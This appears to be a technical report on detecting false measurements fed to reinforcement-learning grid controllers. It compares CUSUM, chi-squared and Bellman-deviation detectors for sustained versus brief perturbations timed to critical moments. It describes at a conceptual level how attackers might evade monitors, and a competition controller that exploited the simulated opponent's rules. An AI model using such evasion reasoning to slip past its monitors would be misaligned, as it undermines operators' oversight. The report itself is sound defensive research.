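# Detecting Sustained and Brief Adversarial Perturbations in Automated Grid Control

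## Learned grid controllers and false measurements

An electricity transmission grid carries power from generators to towns and factories, and its operators adjust it constantly so that no part overloads. Researchers have trained computer programs to choose some of these adjustments. Such a *learned controller* acquires its rules from data or simulation, usually by reinforcement learning, and chooses or recommends actions such as switching off a line or lowering a power station's output. It works from measurements, so anyone who can falsify them may lead it to a wrong action without touching the grid itself. Engineers call a deliberate change to the measurements an adversarial perturbation, or simply a *perturbation*.

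Suppose a line can safely carry 100 megawatts but is carrying 106, and one five-minute reading shows 94. The controller detects no overload and does nothing, and the next reading is correct. Now suppose instead that every reading of that line is two megawatts too low for a month. The controller receives 8,640 false readings in a row, none of them remarkable, and lets the line run slightly hotter than it should. The month of false readings gives a monitor or an operator far more evidence, although a small constant error can also look like a badly calibrated meter. The single false reading may be gone before anyone looks into it. On a quiet night it would probably matter very little, but at a *critical moment*, when a wrong action does far more harm than usual, it could contribute to a blackout.

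### The limits an operator has to keep

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains grid operation to machine-learning researchers through three constraints. First, lines must not overheat. Heat grows with the square of the current, so 10 percent more current produces 21 percent more heat. A hot line expands and sags, and may eventually arc to the ground, which the paper gives as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Second, voltage must stay between 90 and 110 percent of its nominal value. Third, generation must match consumption at every instant. Frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, indicates this balance, and a deviation of about 2 hertz would probably bring down the entire grid.

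The 2020 competition that Kelly and colleagues were preparing tested controllers only on line heating and left voltage and balance to the simulator. The usual measure of heating is a line's loading, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) defines as the power flow through the line divided by its thermal limit. A loading above 1.0 is an overload. If an overload lasts too long, automatic protection disconnects the line. Its power then shifts to other lines, which can overload in turn. Most of the effort in grid operation goes into preventing such a cascade.

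Operators therefore follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to stay within its limits even after losing any single component. For example, suppose two parallel lines have a limit of 100 megawatts each, and if one fails, the other takes on its full flow. If each carries 48 megawatts, they meet the rule because the remaining line would carry 96 after a failure. But if the true flows are 56 and the readings are falsified to 48, the remaining line would carry 112, which exceeds its limit. Neither line is overloaded while both are working and the readings look normal, so the falsification causes harm only if a line fails.

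When the grid risks breaching a limit, operators have several remedies, which Kelly and colleagues rank by cost. The cheapest are switching a line in or out and splitting a substation into two electrically separate parts or rejoining them. Redispatch, which means ordering some generators to produce more and others less, costs more, and cutting off customers costs the most.

### From the meter to the action

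A control cycle begins with sensors at substations. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states, works with data from hundreds of thousands of points every four seconds, according to its *Markets & Operations* page. The readings are noisy, arrive with different delays, and sometimes go missing. A program called a state estimator combines them to give the other control-room programs a consistent base case of current conditions, according to guidance from NERC (2017), the body that writes North American reliability standards. At PJM, the estimate feeds the calculation that sets generator output. PJM's tariff (2022) specifies that this calculation runs for each five-minute target time.

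*State estimation* works because there are more measurements than unknowns. Write z for the readings, x for the unknown condition of the grid (the voltages at every node), and h(x) for the readings that condition x would produce on perfect meters. The standard method picks the x that minimises

Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the typical error of meter i, so that good meters count for more than poor ones. What remains of each reading after subtracting the model's value is its *residual*.

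In a small example, one line brings power into a substation and two take it out. The meters read 100 megawatts in, and 60 and 37 out, so three megawatts are missing. If all three meters are equally good, the estimate spreads the mismatch evenly, at 99 in and 61 and 38 out, and every residual is one megawatt. If someone changes the 60 to 90, the estimate becomes 109 in and 81 and 28 out, and every residual rises to nine megawatts. Residuals this large show that something is wrong, but three meters are too few to identify which one is at fault. A real grid has many more overlapping measurements that can identify it. Detectors are the rules that turn residuals or other signals into an alarm.

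The controller then receives its *observation*, the set of measurements for one time step, and returns an action. An operator or an automatic system carries out the action, the flows shift, and the sensors measure the result. Protection equipment operates independently of the controller and removes faulted components within milliseconds. Operators also check what would happen if a component failed. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes this check as part of a reliability assessment required every thirty minutes, or six five-minute time steps. A perturbation lasting one time step can therefore start and end between two required assessments, though some control rooms may run them more often.

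How a false value can be detected depends on where in this chain it is introduced. A reading altered at the meter or on its way to the control centre still goes through the estimator, which compares it with neighbouring readings. A value altered between the estimator and the controller skips that check, but the operators' screens may still show the true value, in which case a person or a program can compare the two.

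### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning a program improves by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more of it. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, use a typical reward for a grid: a constant minus the operating cost while the grid runs normally, and zero in a blackout. Because a good action now may pay off only hours later, training aims at the total of all future rewards,

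r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with a discount factor γ, usually just under 1, that makes later rewards count for a little less.

Training produces a *policy*, a function that takes an observation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Many methods also estimate an *action value*, the total reward expected from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. If "do nothing" has a value of 40 and "split substation 12" a value of 43, the controller splits the substation. In most modern systems a neural network computes these numbers. The network does not check whether the observation is true, and it will return an action for any list of numbers of the right length, including one that no real grid could produce.

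### Grid2Op and its overload rule

Nobody can let a program learn by trial and error on a live transmission grid, so the French transmission operator RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which use an open-source simulator called Grid2Op. The first edition, in 2019, used a network of 14 substations, and the 2020 edition used a standard test grid of 118. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up. Time advances in five-minute steps, 2,016 to a week, and the simulation ends as soon as any customer loses supply. At each step the controller can choose among more than 70,000 switching actions and also adjust generator output. A later benchmark, *RL2Grid* (2025), extends the task to a month of operation and treats switching as virtually free because it only requires activating a switch remotely.

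The overload rule determines how long a mistake can go uncorrected. According to Grid2Op's *Parameters* page, the simulator by default lets a line exceed its limit for two consecutive time steps and disconnects it if the overload continues. It disconnects a line immediately above a second, higher threshold, which is twice the limit in the page's example. Either way, the line stays out for ten time steps, or fifty minutes. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the 2019 competition also gave controllers two time steps to react. The 2026 edition allows three. These settings were chosen to make the game instructive, and real lines differ, but Kelly and colleagues confirm the general pattern that operators can usually tolerate an overload for a short while as they look for a remedy, and that instant trips are rare.

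Under the default rule, the controller in the opening example has two chances to relieve its overloaded line, and one false reading makes it miss the first. A false reading that triggers a bad switching action can do harm that outlasts the perturbation, because the controller may not be able to reverse the action right away. By default, Grid2Op permits one substation change and one line change per time step, and in the 2026 competition the controller cannot change the same line or substation again for three time steps.

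Some strong competition entries don't use a learned controller. In 2020, four of the top five teams on each of the competition's two tracks used reinforcement learning, but all of them also simulated candidate actions before choosing one. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) used no learned decision rule in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. Their program proposes actions by conventional optimization, simulates each over the next ten minutes and takes the best one. It completed 189 of 208 test weeks in the 2026 competition. The learned components they tried brought no detectable improvement, though they limit this result to the models they tested. False measurements would also be a problem for this design, because every simulation starts from the current observation. One advantage is that each decision comes with a forecast, which an operator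 can compare with the grid's actual behavior.

### False readings, false commands and lost lines

The literature uses "attack" for several different things. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Tampering with rewards or the policy mostly concerns a controller's training and storage. For a controller already operating on a grid, the main distinction is between falsifying the measurements it reads, altering the commands it sends, and physically disconnecting equipment.

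Falsified readings leave the grid itself intact, so they can cause harm only by leading the controller to take an action it should not or to omit one that the grid needs. Altered commands take effect after the controller has decided, so the switchgear may carry out a different action even when the controller chose well. When equipment goes out of service, the grid is weaker, and the measurements reflect this correctly.

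Most experiments in the L2RPN tradition test how controllers cope with lost equipment. The "opponent" in the 2020 competition disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and Pan and colleagues trained a second program to choose which lines to disconnect. Even random disconnections cut one former winning controller's survival on the 14-substation grid from 813 time steps to 343. That is a serious weakness, but the controller was receiving accurate data, so the result doesn't show how it would perform on a healthy grid with false data. Competition scores can also mislead when a controller prevents attacks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed that the 2026 opponent cancels an attack if one of its target lines in that region is already out of service, so their program deliberately keeps selected lines disconnected. Over 764 practice runs it faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when they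 turned this tactic off. They say these figures measure exposure to attacks, not the ability to withstand them.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, a study of congestion management, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) argue for concentrating on falsified observations. They reason that reward functions and trained models sit in secured computer systems from which an operator can restore them quickly, and that commands travel over operational networks with high security standards. They consider measurements more exposed, and note that real grids have missing or wrong values even without an attacker. The paper does not test its assumptions about how well utilities protect the other systems. Even if those assumptions are wrong, a controller that fails on accidental bad data is still a problem.

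### Adversarial perturbations, and two meanings of "single-step"

An attacker chooses the changes in an adversarial perturbation so that their effects add up, whereas ordinary measurement errors point in all directions and partly cancel. An observation of a large grid contains hundreds of numbers. If many of them shift slightly, and each shift moves an action's value in the same direction, the combined effect can change which action has the highest value. Wu and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to neural networks' strong dependence on local gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes) and to nonlinear layers, which amplify small differences. The sensitivity matters most when two actions have nearly equal values, but this is not necessarily dangerous, because both actions may be harmless.

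In this report, a *single-step perturbation* lasts for one time step, which is five minutes in the main simulations. A *brief perturbation* lasts for one or a few time steps, and a *sustained perturbation* repeats over many consecutive time steps. In machine learning, a "single-step" attack usually means one computed with a single gradient calculation, regardless of how long it lasts, while an iterated attack repeats the calculation to refine the result. Tjhay and colleagues use an iterated calculation for perturbations at every time step and a single gradient calculation for perturbations at selected moments, but either method could be used for either kind of perturbation.

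### Where learned controllers stand in late 2026

On transmission grids, learned controllers mostly give advice or are still on trial. After a company conference on AI in October 2026, PJM's chief strategy officer, Aftab Khan, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026) that autonomous operation was not under discussion and that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". The uses he listed include outage planning, forecasting and operator training, and PJM already runs a tool that reviews applications from new power plants. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities similarly use AI for maintenance planning and demand forecasting. Uneven or unauditable outputs limit wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done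 and why. This makes false measurements particularly hard to investigate, because an investigator who suspects a five-minute perturbation needs that record.

European operators have come closer to the control task. RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT are partners in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project that builds assistants for control rooms, including reinforcement-learning controllers that run on Grid2Op. In *AINETUS*, a presentation of the project's software, Bessa states that humans remain accountable and gives April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the components on a virtual machine at RTE. Tjhay and colleagues describe a procedure for such an assistant in which a dispatcher follows the grid at five-minute resolution and receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for another option.

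Switching lines to relieve congestion is already in commercial use. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion*, reports that the US energy regulator approved such a plan for the Southwest Power Pool in August, and that a similar approach had saved the neighbouring Midcontinent market nearly $100 million that year. This is evidence that line switching is valuable, but not of learned control, since ordinary optimization can also choose which lines to switch.

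In the United States, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission pays for AI tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a neural network for state estimation and power-flow calculations, which would put a learned component upstream of the controller. Handling grid layouts absent from its training data remains an open challenge. The clearest case of automatic action is on a smaller scale, in modern relays, which monitor currents and voltages for faults. These are gaining AI features that automate certain controls, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TAIGR* programme, which tests AI for grid use. At the programme's first workshop, many of the vendors and manufacturers eager to sell AI-powered tools acknowledged that they had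 no systematic method for evaluating the risks.

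## The case that long manipulation exposes itself

Well-established statistical theory supports the view that a month of readings two megawatts too low is easier to detect than a single false reading. Each false reading leaves some evidence in the residuals, and a detector that adds it up will eventually raise an alarm, even if no single reading looks unusual. The theory also predicts roughly how long this takes.

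### The evidence in one residual

Suppose a monitor predicts the flow on a line from other data. With untampered readings, the residuals follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of, say, four megawatts. Dividing every residual by four gives them a variance of one, which simplifies the arithmetic. A two-megawatt error then shifts the scaled residuals by 0.5. The sign of the shift doesn't matter here, so we can treat it as positive.

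Let f₀(r) be the probability density of a residual r when the reading is unperturbed, and f₁(r) its density when the reading is perturbed. The *likelihood ratio* f₁(r)/f₀(r) measures how much more likely the residual is under the perturbation than under ordinary noise. The detector raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold.

For a given rate of false alarms, no test of a single residual misses fewer perturbations than the likelihood-ratio test. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites this result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Adding a value r to the set that triggers an alarm adds f₀(r) to false alarms and f₁(r) to detections. The best set therefore starts with the values that have the highest ratio of f₁(r) to f₀(r) and adds others in descending order until false alarms reach the allowed rate.

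For a Gaussian residual with a shift of δ, the logarithm of the ratio is

ℓ(r) = δr − δ²/2

This rises steadily with r, so the test is equivalent to setting a limit on r. A limit of 3.09 produces one false alarm per thousand unaltered readings. With a shift of 0.5, the detector catches the perturbation in only about 0.5% of time steps. The single false reading in the opening example is off by 12 megawatts, or three units, and the same test would catch it 46% of the time.

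### Adding up the evidence

If the residuals are independent of one another, the likelihood ratios of successive time steps multiply, so their logarithms add. After n time steps the total is

L = ℓ(r₁) + ℓ(r₂) + … + ℓ(rₙ) = δ(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) − nδ²/2

and the best test compares this total with a threshold.

The average amount that each time step adds to the total during a perturbation is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

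D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(r) log( f₁(r) / f₀(r) ) dr

This divergence is the evidence per time step. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 2.7. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and then waiting longer does not help. In the Gaussian example it equals δ²/2, so a shift of 0.5 adds 0.125 nats per time step. If the readings have not been manipulated, the total in this example falls by an average of 0.125 nats per step.

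An eighth of a nat is weak evidence, since it raises the likelihood ratio by only 13%. Over 100 time steps, a little more than eight hours, it adds up to 12.5 nats, or a ratio of about 270,000. The gap between the average totals with and without the perturbation grows in proportion to the number of steps, n, while the standard deviation of each total grows only in proportion to √n. After 100 steps, the total averages 12.5 with the perturbation and −12.5 without it, with a standard deviation of 5 in both cases. At the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, the chance of detection rises from 0.5% after one step to 7% after ten, 28% after 25, 67% after 50 and 97% after 100.

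A stateless detector also checks 100 readings in that time, but it evaluates each one separately. It has a 38% chance of raising at least one alarm during the perturbation, and a nearly 10% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 100 unaltered readings. A detector that adds up the evidence across readings detects far more perturbations with far fewer false alarms.

A single time step with a shift of 5, or 20 megawatts in this example, also provides 12.5 nats of evidence, and the detector again catches it in 97% of cases. The total evidence depends on nδ², so it grows with both duration and size. The argument therefore relies on comparing long and short perturbations of the same size, and it is weaker for small persistent biases.

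The calculation also assumes independent residuals, which is optimistic for a power grid, where an error in a forecast or a model can last for hours. In the extreme case where residuals came in runs of ten identical values, 100 time steps would contain only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the chance of detection would drop from 97% to about 7%. Xie and colleagues describe correcting for this by calculating each likelihood ratio conditional on the earlier readings. Under certain conditions the main results still hold, with a different constant in place of D, but the monitor then needs a good model of how residuals depend on one another when there is no manipulation.

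### When the starting time is unknown

The 100-step test begins exactly when the perturbation does. A real monitor does not know that moment. If it starts adding months earlier, the honest readings push the total far below zero, and a later perturbation needs a long time to bring it back up. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. Page published the method in 1954, and its usual form is

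Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + ℓ(rₖ))

with an alarm when W reaches a threshold c. For a shift of 0.5, a residual of 1 adds 0.375 to the total and a residual of 0 subtracts 0.125. With honest readings W keeps returning to zero, and during the perturbation it drifts upwards.

Xie and colleagues give a simulated example with a shift of only 0.1, too small to see in a plot of the readings. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 time steps after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it caused a false alarm at step 112, long before the change at step 500. The 60-step delay was short by luck, since a shift of 0.1 adds an average of 0.005 nats per step, and a climb from 0 to 2 at that rate would take 400 steps.

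Every detector faces this trade-off between speed and false alarms. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, no method has the shortest average delay for every possible starting time at a given false-alarm rate. Lorden therefore judged detectors by their worst-case delay, and in 1971 he proved that CUSUM's is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. According to Xie and colleagues, later researchers proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate. CUSUM's worst case is a perturbation that begins when W is at zero, because any higher value would already be closer to the alarm threshold.

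If T is the average number of time steps between false alarms, Lorden's result, in the form that *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) gives it, is

detection delay ≈ log T / D(f₁‖f₀)

Suppose an operator accepts one false alarm a month. With five-minute time steps, T is 8,640 and its natural logarithm is 9.06. Dividing by 0.125 nats per step gives a detection delay of about 72 steps, or six hours. Whether six hours is soon enough depends on how quickly the perturbation causes harm.

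The table extends the example to other shifts and compares CUSUM with a stateless detector that also produces one false alarm a month.

| Shift in the residual | Evidence per time step | Approximate CUSUM delay | Average wait with a stateless detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 nats | 290 steps (1 day) | 3,340 steps (12 days) |
| 0.5 | 0.125 nats | 72 steps (6 hours) | 1,370 steps (5 days) |
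| 1 | 0.5 nats | 18 steps (1.5 hours) | 273 steps (23 hours) |
| 2 | 2 nats | 4 to 5 steps | 22 steps (2 hours) |
| 5 | 12.5 nats | 1 step | 1 step |

CUSUM saves more steps when the shift is smaller. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of T, going from one false alarm a month to one a year adds only about 20 steps, or an hour and forty minutes, to the six-hour delay.

These delays are approximate. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) shows that a threshold of c = log T keeps false alarms at least T steps apart on average, but this threshold is higher than necessary. If the operator lowers it until false alarms actually come once a month, a more precise approximation puts the delay for the 0.5 shift nearer four hours than six. The simple formula can also underestimate the delay. In *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), simulations of a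 related detector, the Shiryaev test, gave delays of 13.9 and 27.6 steps where the first-order formula gives 9.0 and 22.6. The formula was about five steps too low in both cases, which is a large error for a delay of nine steps but a small one for a delay of several hundred.

A stateless detector is hard to improve on for a perturbation that lasts one time step. Xie and colleagues cite a proof by Pollak and Krieger that, for a given false-alarm rate, such a detector has the highest probability of catching a change in the time step in which it occurs. Earlier residuals contain no information about a perturbation that has not yet started. A utility that wants to catch both brief and sustained perturbations therefore has good reason to run both kinds of detector.

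### Many meters and an unknown perturbation

Evidence accumulates across meters as well as over time. If 16 independent residuals each shift by 0.5, a single time step supplies 2 nats of evidence, and CUSUM's detection delay drops from about six hours to about 23 minutes. This helps the defender detect perturbations that spread small changes over many measurements. However, the calculation assumes that the defender knows the direction and size of each shift in advance.

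In practice the attacker chooses the perturbation and f₁ is unknown. Xie and colleagues describe two general solutions. One is to test all plausible shifts and use the one that fits the data best, and the other is to average over them. Both usually require the monitor to reprocess past data at every time step instead of updating a single number, so practical versions of the first consider only a limited window.

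Control engineers often use a simpler measure, which is the distance of the residuals from zero in any direction. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, define it as

q = rᵀC⁻¹r

where r is now the list of residuals from all meters at one time step and C is their covariance matrix, which describes how large the residuals normally are and how they vary together. If the residuals are uncorrelated, q is the sum of their squares, each divided by its variance. With two meters of unit variance and residuals of 1 and 2, q is 5. For honest Gaussian residuals from m meters, q follows the *chi-squared distribution*, with a mean of m and a variance of 2m.

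The chi-squared detector is stateless and raises an alarm whenever

q > α

For two meters, the false-alarm rate at threshold α is e^(−α/2), so a threshold of 4.61 gives false alarms in 10% of time steps and a threshold of 9.21 in 1%. A q of 5 would raise an alarm at the first threshold but not the second.

The corresponding CUSUM detector adds up q over time after subtracting a constant b at each step:

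Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + qₖ − b)

It raises an alarm and resets S to zero when S exceeds a threshold τ. The constant b is necessary because q is never negative, so without it the sum would keep growing even with unperturbed readings. Murguia and Ruths prove that S stays bounded if b is larger than m, and their simulations suggest that this limit is tight. Over 5,000 time steps, the sum grew steadily when b was 5% below m but not when it was 5% above. However, a much larger b can hide a real perturbation. No exact formula exists for τ, so they calculate it numerically. For a target false-alarm rate of 2%, the simulated rates were between 1.8% and 2.0%.

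Detection is slower when the monitor does not know the direction of the perturbation. With two meters and a shift of 0.5 on one of them, the mean of q rises from 2 to 2.25, but its standard deviation is 2. A test that adds up q therefore needs about 1,600 time steps (five and a half days) to separate genuine from falsified readings as clearly as the likelihood-ratio test does in 100 (eight hours). Evidence still accumulates over a long observation period, but much of that advantage is used to make up for not knowing the direction.

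Murguia and Ruths compare the two detectors by the largest error in the estimated condition of the system that could persist without an alarm. They consider a worst case in which the attacker knows everything about the system and the detector. In the long run, their upper bound for the chi-squared detector is larger than the one for CUSUM by a factor of

√(α/b)

With two meters and b close to its minimum of 2, this factor is about 1.5 at a 10% false-alarm rate and 2.1 at 1%. The paper's text puts it at "at least two times" for the whole range from 1 to 10%, which does not match the formula. The claim is true of α/b, which runs from 2.3 to 4.6, but the square root reaches 2 only when the false-alarm rate is below about 1.8%. The text also states that the two detectors would be equal at a false-alarm rate of 63%, whereas the formula gives 37%. (The 63% is the share of time steps *without* an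 alarm.)

These corrections do not weaken the case for CUSUM much, because few control rooms would accept such false-alarm rates. At five-minute time steps, 1% means about three false alarms a day and 10% about 29. At one false alarm a month, the same formula gives a factor of 3. But the factor depends on keeping b near its minimum. Murguia and Ruths simulated a chemical reactor with b set to twice the minimum, and the factor was only 1.28 at a 2% false-alarm rate. The analysis also assumes a linear system with Gaussian noise, and it covers the size of a persistent error, not the time until an alarm.

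CUSUM has another advantage that the formula does not capture. An attacker would find its current total harder to reconstruct than a stateless detector's fixed threshold, because the total depends on the whole history since the last reset and is not sent over the network.

A middle option is to add up q over a sliding window. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) applies this to a chemical reactor with three measurements and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alarm threshold is 7.81 for a one-step window, which is the ordinary chi-squared detector. It is 21.03 for four steps, or 5.26 per step, and 179.58 for 50 steps, or 3.59 per step. As the window grows, the per-step threshold gets closer to 3, the average of q without an attack, so the detector can respond to a smaller persistent excess. In the simulation, the error that could persist without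 an alarm was largest for the one-step window, smaller for the longer windows and smallest for CUSUM. But a 50-step window also dilutes a single bad reading among 49 normal ones.

### A detector based on the controller's own predictions

All of these detectors need a model that predicts the measurements. A controller trained by reinforcement learning may not have one, but it often has action values, which are also predictions. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) uses them to build a detector. In its scenario, an attacker intercepts the connection between the controller and the physical system, feeds the controller invented observations and also takes over the commands. The detector uses only what the controller receives, so the same reasoning might apply to an attacker who only falsifies measurements,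 but the paper does not test this.

Their method, *Bellman deviation detection*, takes its name from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to what follows it. The value should equal, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The difference in any one time step is the *temporal-difference error*:

d = Q(s, a) − [reward + γV(s′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the learned value of taking action a in state s, V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a controller values splitting a substation at 43. It splits the substation and receives a reward of 5, and the next state is worth 40. With γ at 0.95, the outcome is 5 + 0.95 × 40 = 43, so the error is zero. If the next observation instead shows a state worth 30, the outcome is 33.5 and the error is 9.5.

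One large error is weak evidence of manipulation, because demand and weather also change what happens next. The detector therefore averages the errors separately for each *state-action pair* (a combination of a situation and an action). As the controller visits a pair more often, the random differences cancel out.

Even without an attack, the averages do not settle exactly at zero, because the learned values are imperfect. If each value is wrong by at most ε, an average can end up as far as (1 + γ)ε from zero, with up to ε coming from the value of the action and up to γε from the value of the next state. The detector discards pairs with too few visits and declares an attack if the absolute value of any remaining average exceeds (1 + γ)ε. In practice nobody knows ε exactly, but an overestimate is enough.

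During an attack, the invented observations follow the attacker's own model of the system. Where this model is wrong, the next states have the wrong average value, and the average error shifts. Let Φ be the smallest such shift across all state-action pairs. Errors in the learned values could cancel up to (1 + γ)ε of it, and what remains must still exceed the alarm limit of (1 + γ)ε. This gives what Rani and Franceschetti call the information-advantage condition:

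Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Roughly, the controller's model of the system must be more accurate than the attacker's. With γ at 0.95 and ε at 0.5, the alarm limit is 0.975 and the smallest shift must exceed 1.95. If the condition holds, the probability of detecting the attack without false alarms approaches one as data accumulates. Rani and Franceschetti call the condition both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. But the alarm depends on the largest average, so one frequently visited pair with a big shift can reveal an attack even if another pair has no shift.

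The attacker and the controller both learn from data, and their errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples. Rani and Franceschetti conclude that the controller's training time must grow in proportion to the time the attacker has spent observing the system, and that no detector can improve on this proportionality. The training required also depends heavily on the discount factor γ, through the term (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for the γ of 0.4 in their experiment and about 30,000 for a γ of 0.95. A grid controller, whose γ is close to 1, might therefore need far more training data than the experiment suggests.

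The experiment is a random walk along 11 positions. At each step the controller chooses to move left, stay or move right, but the chosen move succeeds only 60% of the time. Rewards are highest in the middle. In the first test the controller trained on 5,000 samples and the attacker on 1,000. The largest average error stayed below the alarm limit without an attack and settled above it during an attack. Rani and Franceschetti then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of training times, and the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was nearly straight, as the theory predicts.

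That is good evidence for the mathematics, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a grid. The random walk has 33 state-action pairs, and the controller visits most of them repeatedly. A grid controller has far more actions, and because its measurements are continuous, it will almost never make exactly the same observation twice. A grid version would have to group similar situations or use a neural network to estimate the values. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and neural networks to future work.

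The guarantee does extend to attacks that begin after monitoring has started and to attacks that come and go. A late start makes no difference in the limit of infinite data, but in practice it slows detection because the detector takes a plain average of all its data. After 1,000 honest visits to a state-action pair, it takes 1,000 falsified ones to move the average by half the full shift. CUSUM avoids this problem because it returns to zero during honest operation.

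For an intermittent attack, let ν be the long-run fraction of time steps under attack. The average then mixes honest and falsified steps, so the shift shrinks to ν times its full size, and the condition becomes

νΦ > 2(1 + γ)ε

In the numerical example, an attack that is active 10% of the time must cause a shift of more than 19.5 instead of 1.95. The proof applies the same fraction to every state-action pair, which is accurate only if the attacked time steps are spread evenly among the pairs. If the attacked steps are concentrated in a few pairs, the averages for those pairs will shift more and the others less.

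This extension covers attacks that keep recurring, but not a single-step perturbation. One false observation in a month is a fraction of 1/8,640. Collecting more data makes a sustained attack easier to detect, but here each unaltered time step that follows shrinks the fraction further. In the long run ν is zero, so the condition fails however large the false observation was.

The guarantee is also purely asymptotic. It holds as the number of visits to each pair goes to infinity, and it gives no detection delay to compare with CUSUM's six hours. To avoid false alarms, the detector discards a pair's average until the pair has had enough visits. On a grid, the pairs with too few visits would tend to be those from unusual situations, such as a heat wave with two major lines already out of service. A controller might face that situation once in several years, so the detector would have no usable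 average for it.

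## The case that brief perturbations at critical moments are more dangerous

Researchers who consider brief perturbations the greater threat argue that at most time steps the controller could take almost any action without harm, but at a few its choice matters a great deal, such as during a heat wave when two major lines are already out of service. A false observation at one of those moments could do as much damage as weeks of false readings, and it would leave much less evidence for a monitor to detect.

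### The Atari experiments

The argument goes back to Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, who studied programs that had learned to play five Atari video games. Earlier researchers had perturbed every image the program received. Lin and colleagues thought this ignored that some time steps matter more than others. In Pong, a table-tennis game, it makes no difference which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. In one of their examples, a small change to the image at time step 84 made the program move down instead of up and miss the ball, while a change at step 25 did not affect the score.

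They then perturbed only the time steps at which the program strongly preferred one action to another, changing each pixel by at most about 0.7% of its brightness range. On average, perturbing 25% of the time steps lowered the score as much as perturbing all of them. The effect appeared with both training methods they tried. In most of the games, though not in Pong, programs that learned action values were more vulnerable than programs that also learned action probabilities directly.

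This result started a line of research, but it is weaker evidence for the danger of brief perturbations than it may seem. A quarter of the time steps in a simulated week of grid operation would be 504 steps, or 42 hours of false data. Lin and colleagues also did not perturb the same number of steps at random times for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from good timing. A game score has a minimum, and if perturbing a quarter of the steps is enough to reach it, perturbing the rest can't lower the score further. The attacker in these experiments also had full access to the program's neural network.

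Lin and colleagues argued that perturbing fewer steps helps an attacker avoid detection, but they didn't run a detector. Behzadan and Munir's (2018) survey of security in reinforcement learning, *The Faults in Our π\*s*, repeats the point that constant perturbation may be easy to detect, but it cites Lin and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support. The survey also observes that many learned controllers still choose their actions partly at random after training, which makes an attack harder to tell from normal behavior. This does support the argument, because it makes a single odd action weak evidence of an attack.

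### Why timing could matter on a grid

On a grid, the harm a perturbation can do depends on spare capacity, much as it depends on the ball's distance in Pong. The false reading in the opening example was 12 megawatts too low and hid an overload. If the same line had been carrying only 50 megawatts, the controller would have seen 38, and neither load would require action. The residual is equally large in both cases, so a detector has the same evidence, but only the error on the overloaded line can do harm.

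A heavily loaded grid also leaves fewer ways to correct a mistake. A controller can relieve an overload by switching power onto neighboring lines that are half empty, but the same action overloads lines that are already at 95% of their limits. Redispatch might still work, but only if generators in the right places can produce more. A mistake that one switching action would fix under light load could therefore leave customers without power when the grid is heavily loaded.

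Switching actions also outlast the false readings that cause them. Suppose one false observation leads the controller to disconnect a line that the grid needs. Five minutes later the readings are correct again, and they show an overload elsewhere. Under the 2026 L2RPN rules, the controller must wait three steps before it can reconnect the line, and it has only that long to deal with the overload. Unless it finds another remedy, the overloaded line may disconnect too. Grid2Op keeps that line out for another fifty minutes by default, so five minutes of false data could weaken the grid for more than an hour.

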